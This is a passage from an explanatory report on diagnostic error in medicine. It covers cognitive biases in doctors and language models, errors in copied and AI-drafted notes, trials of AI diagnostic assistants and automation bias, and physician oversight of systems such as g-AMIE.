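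A randomised trial by Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021), *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, avoids that uncertainty, though it used a mannequin instead of a real patient. Participants assessed a simulated patient who was having a heart attack and was voiced by an experienced physician. In one version, the patient said that his family doctor had sent him in because of an emergency. In another, he said that the family doctor suspected a lung clot. The rest of his script was the same.

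In the trial, one sentence suggesting a wrong diagnosis, which the patient passed on from another doctor, made physicians and medical students less accurate. Without it, 20 of 21 physicians and 48 of 52 students made the correct diagnosis. With it, 15 of 23 physicians and 14 of 52 students did, although they had an extra minute. The physicians who misdiagnosed the patient had about as many years of practice as those who didn't. The physician part of the trial was small and stopped early, which tends to exaggerate an effect, but the drop among the students is too large to explain that way.

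Language models also anchor on whatever comes first in a conversation. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on assigning urgency levels to emergency patients from progressively longer portions of a simulated conversation with a nurse. Removing the first four turns, which contain the main complaint, changed the models' accuracy at every later point, while removing later turns changed almost nothing. Claude and GPT could identify warning signs in those later turns when asked to list them, but failed to use them when assigning urgency.

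Three clinicians then read 50 of the same conversations and chose when to commit to an answer. They tended to wait longer than the models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the correct urgency and 0 is chance, all three scored at least 0.88, while the best model scored 0.295. These scores measure urgency, so the size of the gap may not carry over to diagnosis. A similar bias appears in *CLIMB* (2026), though. When patients had two equally severe conditions, GPT-5.6 identified the one whose findings opened the consultation about twice as often as the other.

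Feng and colleagues also shuffled the order of the early findings, and the outcome changed in 29.0% to 52.9% of cases, depending on the model. Some of that is probably general instability, because the models' answers also varied when the researchers added text with no diagnostic value. Still, patients don't report their symptoms in textbook order. If a patient mentions a swollen calf only at the end of the visit, even a perfect transcript may help little if the software has already settled on asthma.

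### Questions that can only confirm

Anchoring affects how much weight a finding gets, while confirmation bias affects which findings anyone looks for. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* describes confirmation bias as selectively spending time on information that supports the first impression, which can mean nobody even considers the correct diagnosis.

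Both studies of doctors show this in the choice of tests. In the veterans' hospitals, patients with the heart-failure label had fewer tests for clots and more blood tests for heart failure (78.0% against 71.1%). Meyer's physicians who had heard about a lung clot more often ordered a blood test for clots and examined the patient's legs, and far fewer gave nitroglycerine, a treatment for heart pain. Among the students, those who reached the right answer had more often asked what the pain felt like and whether it spread. Students who already knew that these features were typical of a heart attack were no more likely to ask about them.

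Models make the same kind of mistake. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a model that inferred HIV from two drugs on a patient's record, co-trimoxazole and valaciclovir. It did not account for the fact that doctors also routinely prescribe both drugs after chemotherapy. The model then pursued a diagnosis of Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with HIV, and missed the more likely explanation, a lymphoma that had come back. In another case, a model kept to a diagnosis of infection through three rounds of new data, including molecular results, and never identified the patient's relapsed bone marrow disease.

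### How a label gains weight as it travels

Diagnostic momentum is the tendency of a diagnosis to become more accepted as it passes from one clinician to the next without new evidence. It usually happens through referrals. Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question*, note that family doctors commonly suggest a diagnosis when they send a patient to hospital. This is often useful because the family doctor may know the patient well.

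The next doctor can go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a family doctor sees the swollen calf and writes "possible clot" in the letter. The calf alone justifies a chance of 17.4%. If the hospital doctor counts the letter and the calf as separate evidence, multiplying the odds by 4 twice, the chance appears to be 45.7%. Double counting a wrong label can likewise make a clot seem less likely than it is. Three notes that say "anxiety" look like three opinions, though the second and third writers may only have read the first note.

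Patients notice when doctors rely on an earlier error in their records. One patient surveyed in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) had been sober for six years, but the record described a social drinker, and each new doctor who read it believed it.

Diagnostic labels also pass from doctors to software. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 21 configurations of eight models 61 difficult published cases, with and without a clinician's list of possible diagnoses. When the list lacked the correct diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis less often than they did without a list, by 5.4 percentage points on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Most configurations that reasoned longer before answering were affected little,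 so this weakness may be shrinking. A list that contained the correct diagnosis raised the models' score by 20.4 points, partly because they repeated it.

The models had instructions to do their own analysis, and a doctor reading their output could not have told which items merely repeated what the models had been told. The obvious precaution is to ask the software before telling it what one suspects. Lopez and colleagues found that explicitly stating the clinician's uncertainty also restored the lost accuracy in the three models they tested. Patients can mislead software similarly. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, the diagnostic accuracy of six models fell markedly when the simulated patient voiced biased beliefs about the illness.

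### Copied notes and the software that reads them

Doctors were spreading errors through the record long before AI scribes. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, found that 50.1% of the words in 104 million clinical notes duplicated earlier notes. About half of the duplicated text came from notes by other authors.

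Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, examined how copying text affects the accuracy of notes in one American intensive care unit. The share of copied text in notes by residents (doctors in training) rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022. A reviewer checked the copied text in 173 notes against orders, test results and other records, and found at least one error in 149 of them (86%). Of the 521 errors, 61% were omissions. Many were small, such as an unrecorded antibiotic or a missed item on a safety checklist, so the 86% is not a rate of wrong diagnoses.

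Of the 173 notes, 131 had copied text in the physical examination, and in 18 the whole examination came from another author. The reviewer could not fully check the physical examinations, because orders and laboratory results can't show whether anyone listened to the patient's chest that day. The study counted no errors in that section, but the reviewer would have missed an invented normal leg examination.

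Scribes might reduce copying because they write from the conversation. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports less copied-forward text in AI-assisted emergency notes, though the researchers did not measure accuracy. But *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* raises the concern that AI errors may be more uniform and less conspicuous than human ones, and so more likely to pass into other systems unnoticed.

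Those other systems increasingly include LLMs that summarise the record for the next doctor. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested how such a model handles a diagnosis that should not be there. They took hospital records from before LLMs existed and had one model rewrite a passage in each. They then made a second copy of each record in which the same passage also mentioned an unconfirmed diagnosis as a possibility. Another model summarised the hospital stay from each copy.

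The planted diagnosis appeared only in the summary of the altered record in 24.6% of cases when it was a condition that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was one that rarely does. Rates for five other summarising models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The summaries almost always kept "possible" or a similar qualifier, and at most 0.6% stated the diagnosis as confirmed. Still, the diagnosis had moved from one passage in a long record into the summary, which the next doctor is most likely to read. The usual automatic measures of summary quality did not detect the change.

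A clinician on the team reviewed 24 of the pairs and considered only 14 of the planted diagnoses unsupported by the record. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The numbers are small, and the experiment covered only one round of reading and writing, while a real record goes through many.

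Notes may also become training data. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) reports that when successive generations of models were trained on AI-written clinical text, their discharge instructions lost 69.1% of the medication details and filled with generic advice.

### Which errors come to light

Errors that prompt a check are more likely to be caught than errors that prevent one. In one of Jiang's noisy recordings, a patient said "I don't see that larger circular rash" and the transcript omitted "don't". A doctor who reads about a circular rash will look at the skin and find none. The patient whose calf swelling was omitted gets no scan, so no result contradicts the note.

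Tests done whether or not anyone suspects the disease are therefore valuable. In Meyer's trial, 21 of the 23 physicians given the wrong suggestion either made the correct diagnosis or ordered a full heart tracing, which would most likely have revealed the heart attack. Only 28 of the 52 students did. A department that records a tracing for everyone with chest pain would probably have protected the other 24 students' patients.

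Doctors correct some errors later, because patients who don't improve come back. In the veterans' hospitals, doctors found fewer clots during the emergency visit when the label mentioned heart failure, but by 30 days the rate of diagnosed clots was the same with or without that mention. Ly and colleagues did not measure whether the delay harmed anyone. They also assumed that a missed clot goes on causing symptoms until someone finds it, so a patient who died without a diagnosis would not appear in the figures.

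Follow-up can also seem to confirm a mistaken diagnosis. If the doctor treating the woman with the sore knee blamed heavy periods and prescribed iron, her blood count could well improve for a while even as her stomach went on bleeding.

Omissions are the errors least likely to be corrected because, as Sorin and Klang point out, the note does not show them. If the note leaves out breathlessness, the next clinician may not know that anyone discussed it. Automatic checking has the same weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a test outside medicine in which models compared an original document with an edited copy. The models were good at spotting insertions, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% on deletions, even though they had the original.

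The patient may still catch the error, because she knows what she said. Bell and colleagues surveyed patients of three American health systems in 2017, before AI scribes. Of the 22,889 who had read their notes, 21.1% reported a mistake, and 42% of those considered it serious. Wrong diagnoses were the most common of the mistakes that patients called very serious. One patient had complained of difficulty breathing for more than three months, but the notes never mentioned it and described normal breathing at each visit. In another survey, *Users' Experiences With Online Access to Electronic Health Records*, a patient who had reported rectal bleeding read in the record that there had been none.

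These are patients' own judgements, and only about a fifth of those Bell and colleagues invited replied, so the true rate could be quite different. An objection also helps only if someone acts on it, and correcting the original note does not correct the letters and later notes that already repeat the error. Patients with no more than a high-school education were 43% less likely to report a serious mistake than college graduates, and those who mainly spoke a language other than English or Spanish at home were 40% less likely than English speakers. Their notes are unlikely to be more accurate, especially now that speech recognition makes more errors with non-native speakers.

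## How AI suggestions change a physician's diagnosis

Meyer and colleagues staged a simulated heart attack in which one wrong suggestion from an absent family doctor misled experienced physicians. Software can now put such a suggestion on the doctor's screen while the patient is still talking. Doctors can accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs, which is called automation bias. They can also ignore correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion when the cause is distrust of the software.

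Suppose the doctor seeing the woman with the sore knee has an assistant that ranks an underactive thyroid first. If the doctor orders a thyroid test and never asks about painkillers, that is automation bias. If the assistant instead suggests asking about painkillers and the doctor ignores it, already sure the patient has a thyroid problem, her stomach also keeps bleeding. A warning that makes doctors doubt every suggestion would help in the first case but do harm in the second.

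Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, long before chatbots, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. In a study cited in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians did not correct a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in about a quarter of cases. In 10%, the error led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

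Experience gives physicians some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Unlike a radiologist, who can look at the image again, a doctor in conversation has to think of another question to ask to check a suggestion.

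### An assistant that listens to the consultation

The closest test of AI advice during a conversation is *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, which Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro published in September 2026. In the spring of 2025, thirteen family doctors from the Madrid region each held 20 online voice consultations. GPT-4o played the patients, using 40 written cases that the researchers chose for their difficulty. It answered only what the doctor asked, gave examination findings on request and refused requests for laboratory tests or scans.

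The assistant, made by Medsys AI, had no access to the written case. It transcribed the dialogue as it happened and sent the text to two LLM-based components. One searched more than 1,000 clinical guidelines for relevant advice, and the other proposed diagnoses. The screen listed possible diagnoses with brief reasons, along with questions to ask and examinations to consider, and the list changed as the conversation went on. Doctors could ignore all of it. At the end, they submitted up to three diagnoses, which three other family physicians marked without knowing whether the doctor had seen any suggestions.

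The researchers randomly chose whether the assistant was visible in each consultation. The accuracy figures below are adjusted for differences between doctors and cases.

| Outcome | Without the assistant (120 consultations) | With the assistant (140 consultations) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis among up to three submitted | 62.3% | 74.6% |
| Correct diagnosis submitted first | 47.8% | 57.0% |
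| Average length of consultation | 329 seconds | 364 seconds |

The assistant raised doctors' top-3 accuracy by 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6), or about one more list containing the right illness for every eight consultations. The gain in top-1 accuracy was smaller and could be due to chance, so the evidence that the assistant helped doctors list the right illness is stronger than the evidence that it helped them put it first. A better list is still useful because it guides which tests the doctor orders next. Consultations took 35 seconds (10.7%) longer with the assistant.

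Nearly all of the gain came from the harder cases. In the hardest quarter, top-3 accuracy was 43.9 points higher with the assistant, while in the easiest quarter it was 7.7 points lower. Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers defined a hard case, which was one that doctors without the assistant often got wrong. A case those doctors got wrong by chance would count as hard and leave plenty of room for improvement. The loss on easy cases still deserves a proper test, since easy cases are most of a family doctor's work.

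The comparison also favoured the assistant. The researchers told doctors in both groups not to look anything up, but a family doctor can normally check a guideline or ask a colleague, which would probably narrow the gap. GPT-4o played the patients and powered much of the assistant, so the patients may have described their symptoms in ways that were easy for the assistant to interpret. Medsys AI supplied the licence for the assistant and is listed among the authors' affiliations.

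### Why the assistant also ran where nobody could see it

The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 assisted consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of those 51 (57%). The assistant did not necessarily cause these errors, because a hard case can mislead a doctor and a model in the same way. If a patient with a lung clot sounds exactly like someone with asthma, both may diagnose asthma without either having influenced the other.

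To measure this overlap, Cusacovich and colleagues also ran the assistant in the unassisted consultations but hid its suggestions. Its leading suggestion was wrong in 47 of these 120 consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched that wrong suggestion in 19 of the 47. After adjustment, doctors matched a wrong suggestion 38.8% of the time when it was hidden and 55.8% when they could see it. Only the difference, about 17 percentage points, can be due to seeing the suggestion. That is eight or nine of the 29 matches that occurred when the suggestion was visible, and the other 20 or so would probably have happened anyway.

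The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points in the assistant's favour to 36.8 points against it. Chance matches between two wrong suggestions are also not quite comparable across the groups, because the visible assistant influenced which questions doctors asked, and therefore its own later input, while the hidden assistant processed conversations that doctors led alone.

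In the published counts, doctors' first diagnosis matched a correct suggestion in 73 of 89 consultations (82%) when they could see it and in 47 of 73 (64%) when they could not. Seeing a suggestion raised agreement by about 18 points when it was right and about 17 when it was wrong. These are raw counts from a small study, but they give no sign that the doctors could tell good suggestions from bad ones. The doctors did better overall with visible suggestions because the assistant was right more often than it was wrong.

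### Deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can measure the effect of bad advice more precisely by planting errors in it. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues did this with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual reference sources. Half received the recommendations unchanged, while the others received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

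Doctors could choose whether to use the AI's recommendations. Reviewers who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% for doctors given unchanged AI advice and 73.3% for those given advice with planted errors, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1% with the errors.

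These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. Some of that gap comes from the correct advice the first group received, and because the trial had no group without AI, it can't show that bad advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that also measured their accuracy without AI. Correct AI advice helped them a great deal, and wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without it.

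In the Pakistani trial, the advice was wrong in half of the cases, far more often than a doctor would tolerate for long in practice. A tool that is wrong once in fifty cases would do less harm overall, but a doctor would have less reason to suspect the one wrong answer.

### When access to a better answer did not help

In the first widely discussed trial of LLM advice, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as conventional resources such as medical reference sites and Google, and the other half had only the conventional resources. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%.

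Many of the doctors with GPT-4 did not agree with its diagnosis or take it into account, according to Stanford HAI's *Can AI Improve Medical Diagnostic Accuracy?* (2024). Distrust may be only part of the reason they scored lower than GPT-4 alone. The scoring gave points for listing the evidence for and against each diagnosis, which an LLM does consistently. Jonathan Chen, the senior author, suggested that doctors who feel they have the answer don't spend time writing out every step. Doctors also had to decide what to type into GPT-4, and few of them used it often.

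Later trials mostly found larger benefits. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases and scoring with 70 American doctors. They replaced the ordinary chat window with a version of GPT-4 instructed to work through the case with the doctor. The doctor and the model each analysed the case, and the model then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors scored 82% to 85% with this system and 75% with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 87%.

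The 75% came from the doctors in one group before they consulted the model, so some of their improvement may have come from looking at the case a second time. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* had a separate control group. Among its 68 students, those with an LLM identified the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. 85.3% of the students with an LLM correctly diagnosed one rare inflammation of the blood vessels, and none of the others did. People with less knowledge have more to gain, and the Spanish results also suggest this, since the doctors who did worst unaided improved most.

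None of these trials found that doctors with AI clearly beat the AI alone. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an essay in which Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and bioethicist, and three co-authors cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. In those experiments, adding a person improved results when people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. The essay's writers blame algorithm aversion, which they say appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts.

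The essay's argument depends on the AI being reliably better at the task, and most of the evidence for that comes from simulations and written cases. The doctor and the model have the same facts in a written case, but in a real visit the doctor can see signs, such as pale eyelids, that may be missing from the assistant's input, so overruling it may be the right decision. Two of the essay's four authors also have business interests in medical AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai Health and OpenAI.

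### Clinics in Kenya and Nigeria

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tested AI advice with real patients. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who complete three years of training and a one-year supervised internship. Its first AI assistant, in 2024, worked only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits, and Penda's reviewers found many cases where clinicians had not acted on correct and useful advice.

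*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the redesigned version, AI Consult. Whenever the clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the patient's complaint or the diagnosis, GPT-4o checks what the clinician has typed so far. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell marks advice the clinician may open, and the clinician must read and acknowledge a red pop-up before continuing. Penda had first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

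Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 32% fewer history-taking errors than clinicians without it, according to physicians who reviewed the records. All but one of the researchers worked at Penda or at OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. One Penda clinician told WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* about a child she would otherwise have sent home. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment.

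Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether AI Consult improved patient outcomes in a randomised trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the estimate favoured AI Consult but was compatible with no effect. Because few treatments failed in either group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

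An expert panel also examined 1,000 of the red alerts. It considered 918 safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases, most of which must have involved good advice. The main problem at Penda was therefore that clinicians under-used the advice. However, the panel had not met the patients, and some clinicians may have had reasons they did not write down.

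Both Penda studies found that AI Consult improved what clinicians wrote. In the trial, reviewers were more likely to consider the recorded diagnosis appropriate when the clinician had used AI Consult. An experiment in Kano, Nigeria, suggests that better notes may not mean better diagnosis. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had community health workers write a plan for each of the 660 patients they saw, then revise it after feedback from an LLM. A physician at the clinic independently examined and treated the same patients, and later compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

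After receiving feedback from the LLM, the health workers changed their diagnoses for 41% of patients and their prescriptions for 54%. Academic doctors who later read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests showed no significant increase in the number of infections and anaemias the plans would have detected. The feedback improved somewhat when the researchers gave the LLM the symptoms the physician had recorded, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

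The Nigerian results cast some doubt on the 16% reduction in errors at Penda, because Penda's reviewers also worked from the record, where a more complete note looks like better care. The health workers in Kano also followed about a third of the LLM's recommendations, but were only slightly more likely than chance to follow the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. The Spanish counts suggest that fully qualified doctors also have trouble picking out the helpful recommendations.

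### What reduces over-reliance

Training is the easiest remedy for hospitals to introduce. It may help doctors benefit more from good advice, according to recent trials cited by Cusacovich and colleagues. But the doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate an LLM's answers, and planted errors still lowered their scores by 14 points. There was no untrained group for comparison, so we can't tell whether their scores would have fallen further without the training.

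Another remedy is for doctors to write down their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned doctors to give their answer before or after seeing the AI's. Overall scores were similar, but doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Those who answered first improved in 52 cases after seeing the AI's answer and got worse in 12. The researchers planted no errors, so the AI was usually right, and the doctors who relied on it most had the advantage. Answering first is meant to protect patients when the AI is wrong, which this trial was not designed to measure. The health workers in Kano also answered first, and they were still not good at choosing which advice to take.

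When doctors commit to a diagnosis first, they can also influence the software's suggestions. In tests by Lopez and colleagues, when doctors pasted in their own answers before asking for the AI's, all three of their diagnoses appeared in its list in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Instructing the AI to analyse the case independently did not prevent this. It is therefore safer to run the software first but hide its list until the doctor has committed. An ambient assistant could do this easily because it already processes the conversation.

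Explanations of AI suggestions give the doctor something to check, but they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. People also defer more when an answer is hard to verify, so an explanation is probably most useful when it points to a fact the doctor can check immediately. For example, "Probable bleeding, because she takes ibuprofen daily" prompts the doctor to ask about the colour of her stools, while a fluent paragraph about the causes of fatigue does not.

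The best direct evidence so far supports showing doctors how far to trust each AI suggestion. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which they had deliberately made wrong. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

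Each rating was the average of scores given by three LLMs from different model families. ChatGPT's own confidence would have been a poor guide if it behaved like AMIE's in the Boston study. Other models may easily spot a planted error because it departs from what a good model would say. They would be less likely to flag a natural error that they all tend to make, or one caused by a fact missing from the transcript. The doctors also received the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which of them helped.

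Warnings only work if doctors keep reading them. At Penda, alerts that went off too easily made the tool hard to use, and the team found that clinicians might start to ignore them. The team therefore stopped issuing red alerts for many gaps in the history, although the missing questions were reasonable to ask. This reserved clinicians' attention for the most serious problems, but it also removed some of the prompts most likely to uncover a painkiller nobody had asked about.

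### Loss of skill

A doctor who relies on software for years may become worse at working without it, and so less able to notice its mistakes. The evidence doctors cite most comes from colonoscopy, where Medical Economics describes specialists becoming less proficient after using AI to help them find growths. The study was observational, so other changes over the same period may explain the decline, and finding a growth on a video is a different skill from taking a patient's history.

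Most concerns about AI's effect on diagnostic reasoning are still predictions. *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, a review of how trainees use these tools, cites viewpoint and survey-based papers warning that less experienced learners may accept fluent answers too early. Trainees have the most to lose because they would be skipping practice they have not yet had. The rheumatology students scored far higher with an LLM than without one, but those scores measure their performance with the tool, which may differ from what they had learned.

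The software may also teach clinicians. At Penda, the share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the earlier study among clinicians who could see the alerts. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes before the software flagged them. Clinicians may also have learned what to type to avoid alerts, such as always entering the vital signs. Removing the tool for a few weeks and observing visits would help distinguish these explanations and show whether clinicians had lost any skill while using it.

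## How physicians oversee the system, and what their review catches

Some AI systems suggest diagnoses during a visit, while the doctor is still questioning the patient. Others complete an interview, note or message before the doctor reviews it. The doctor can still change almost anything in it, but has to spot the problem first, often without the patient there to ask.

### Four forms of oversight

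A doctor can supervise a system while it talks to the patient, review its advice before the patient gets it, check a drafted note before signing it, or look at a sample of cases later.

| Form of oversight | Doctor's time per patient | What the doctor can see | What the doctor can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live supervision | As long as the chat lasts | The conversation as it happens | Bad advice, a missed question or an unnoticed emergency |
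| Review before release | About 60% of a full typed consultation, in the one trial that estimated it | The transcript, the draft note and the draft message to the patient | Any diagnosis or advice, because the patient has had none yet |
| Signing a drafted note | Varies widely between doctors | The draft, and whatever the doctor remembers of the visit | Errors in the record, but not advice the patient has already heard |
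| Sampling afterwards | Very little, averaged over all patients | Notes, later test results, and recordings if the clinic keeps them | The same error in later patients |

Physicians in the Boston study of AMIE watched every chat live to the end. Mo, a chat service from the telehealth company Alan, uses a less demanding form of supervision that allows a short delay. It assigns each conversation to a general practitioner, who must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over. A patient may therefore read a bad reply before the doctor does. Both approaches require a doctor to be available when the patient is, which limits how many patients the service can take.

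Reviewing before release removes that limit. K Health, an American virtual clinic, has a chatbot interview the patient and propose diagnoses and treatments. A clinician then reads the transcript and deals with the patient personally. A doctor who signs an ambient scribe's note was in the room, so they can also check the draft against their own memory of the visit.

Sampling can be informal. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analysed 428 survey responses from 279 physicians who used scribes. Some physicians reported notes with invented diagnoses and examination findings, wrong immunisation records and missing symptoms, although notes generally needed little editing. Such feedback includes only the errors that physicians noticed.

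A formal audit can find the others, and AI has made audits cheap. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on model calls to check 565 notes, or less than a dollar each. But their sample of 115 notes put the share with a verified error between 20.5% and 36.6%, a range too wide to distinguish two products whose error rates differ by ten percentage points. An audit of that size is better at revealing recurring errors, such as a scribe documenting physical examinations after telephone calls, which an individual doctor might mistake for one-off slips.

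### How g-AMIE withholds its advice

The best documented system for physician review before release is g-AMIE, short for guardrailed AMIE. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) allow it to take a history but not to give individualized medical advice, which they define as any patient-specific diagnosis or recommendation about tests, treatment or lifestyle. Its three agents use the same LLM, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with different instructions.

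1. The dialogue agent interviews the patient by text, much as AMIE did in Boston, but does not present possible diagnoses. At the end it summarises what it has heard, asks the patient to correct it, and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.
2. The guardrail agent reads each reply before the patient does. If it finds individualized advice, it rewrites the reply, with at most three attempts so that the patient isn't kept waiting.
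3. The SOAP note agent writes the Subjective and Objective sections from the transcript. It then uses the transcript and those two sections to write the Assessment and Plan, and finally drafts a plain-language message to the patient.
4. The overseeing doctor opens a screen called the clinician cockpit, with the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. The doctor can edit the note and the message, then either releases the message or asks for a follow-up consultation with the patient.

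The second agent is there because a worried patient will press for an answer, and a model trained to be helpful may give one. When a simulated patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE replied that it couldn't give a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities.

However, the line between a question and advice is not always clear. Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations and agreed on 80% of them. The guardrail's judgements matched the reference labels about 96% of the time, but those labels came from the two students who agreed most with each other, so the figure probably overstates its accuracy on ambiguous cases.

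Writing the note in stages follows the way doctors reason, but it also means an early error can affect the diagnosis. In one scenario, g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then cited the absence of that pain as a reason to consider an inflamed gallbladder less likely. A doctor who read only the Assessment would have found the argument sensible, even though its premise was false.

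The transcript on the left of the screen is there so that the doctor can catch this, and all the doctors who helped design the cockpit wanted it. But it can't show the answer to a question that g-AMIE never asked. If g-AMIE didn't ask the woman with the sore knee about painkillers, the doctor would see an accurate note of an incomplete conversation. To learn about the ibuprofen, the doctor would have to notice the gap and ask for a follow-up.

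### Sixty scenarios with actors

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement on 60 invented cases played by actors. They compared it with two groups: 20 primary care doctors early in their careers, and a group of 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants, who often work under a doctor's supervision. Both groups interviewed the actors by text chat, under the same ban on giving advice, and wrote their own notes and messages. Twenty more experienced primary care doctors then reviewed the cases without being told who had done the interview, and 19 other doctors rated the results.

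| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews that kept to the ban on advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first, as graded by an LLM | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Messages that the overseeing doctor released, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Favourable ratings for overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

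g-AMIE also covered 64.2% of the warning signs that the scenario writers thought worth asking about, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two human groups. Its rate of confabulation, meaning details in the note that did not match the conversation, was 12.5%, and the clinicians misremembered details at similar rates (14.3% and 21%).

The trial is weak evidence that g-AMIE interviews better than clinicians. The clinicians had to type, and none had trained for the workflow. Doctors also learn to link their questions to a diagnosis, so forbidding them to mention one may have disrupted their interviews. Stutz and Harris (2025) say in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* that the design probably underestimates clinicians considerably. They add that the result on withholding advice rests on a single rating per case, although raters had often disagreed on that question before. Alphabet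 funded this study too.

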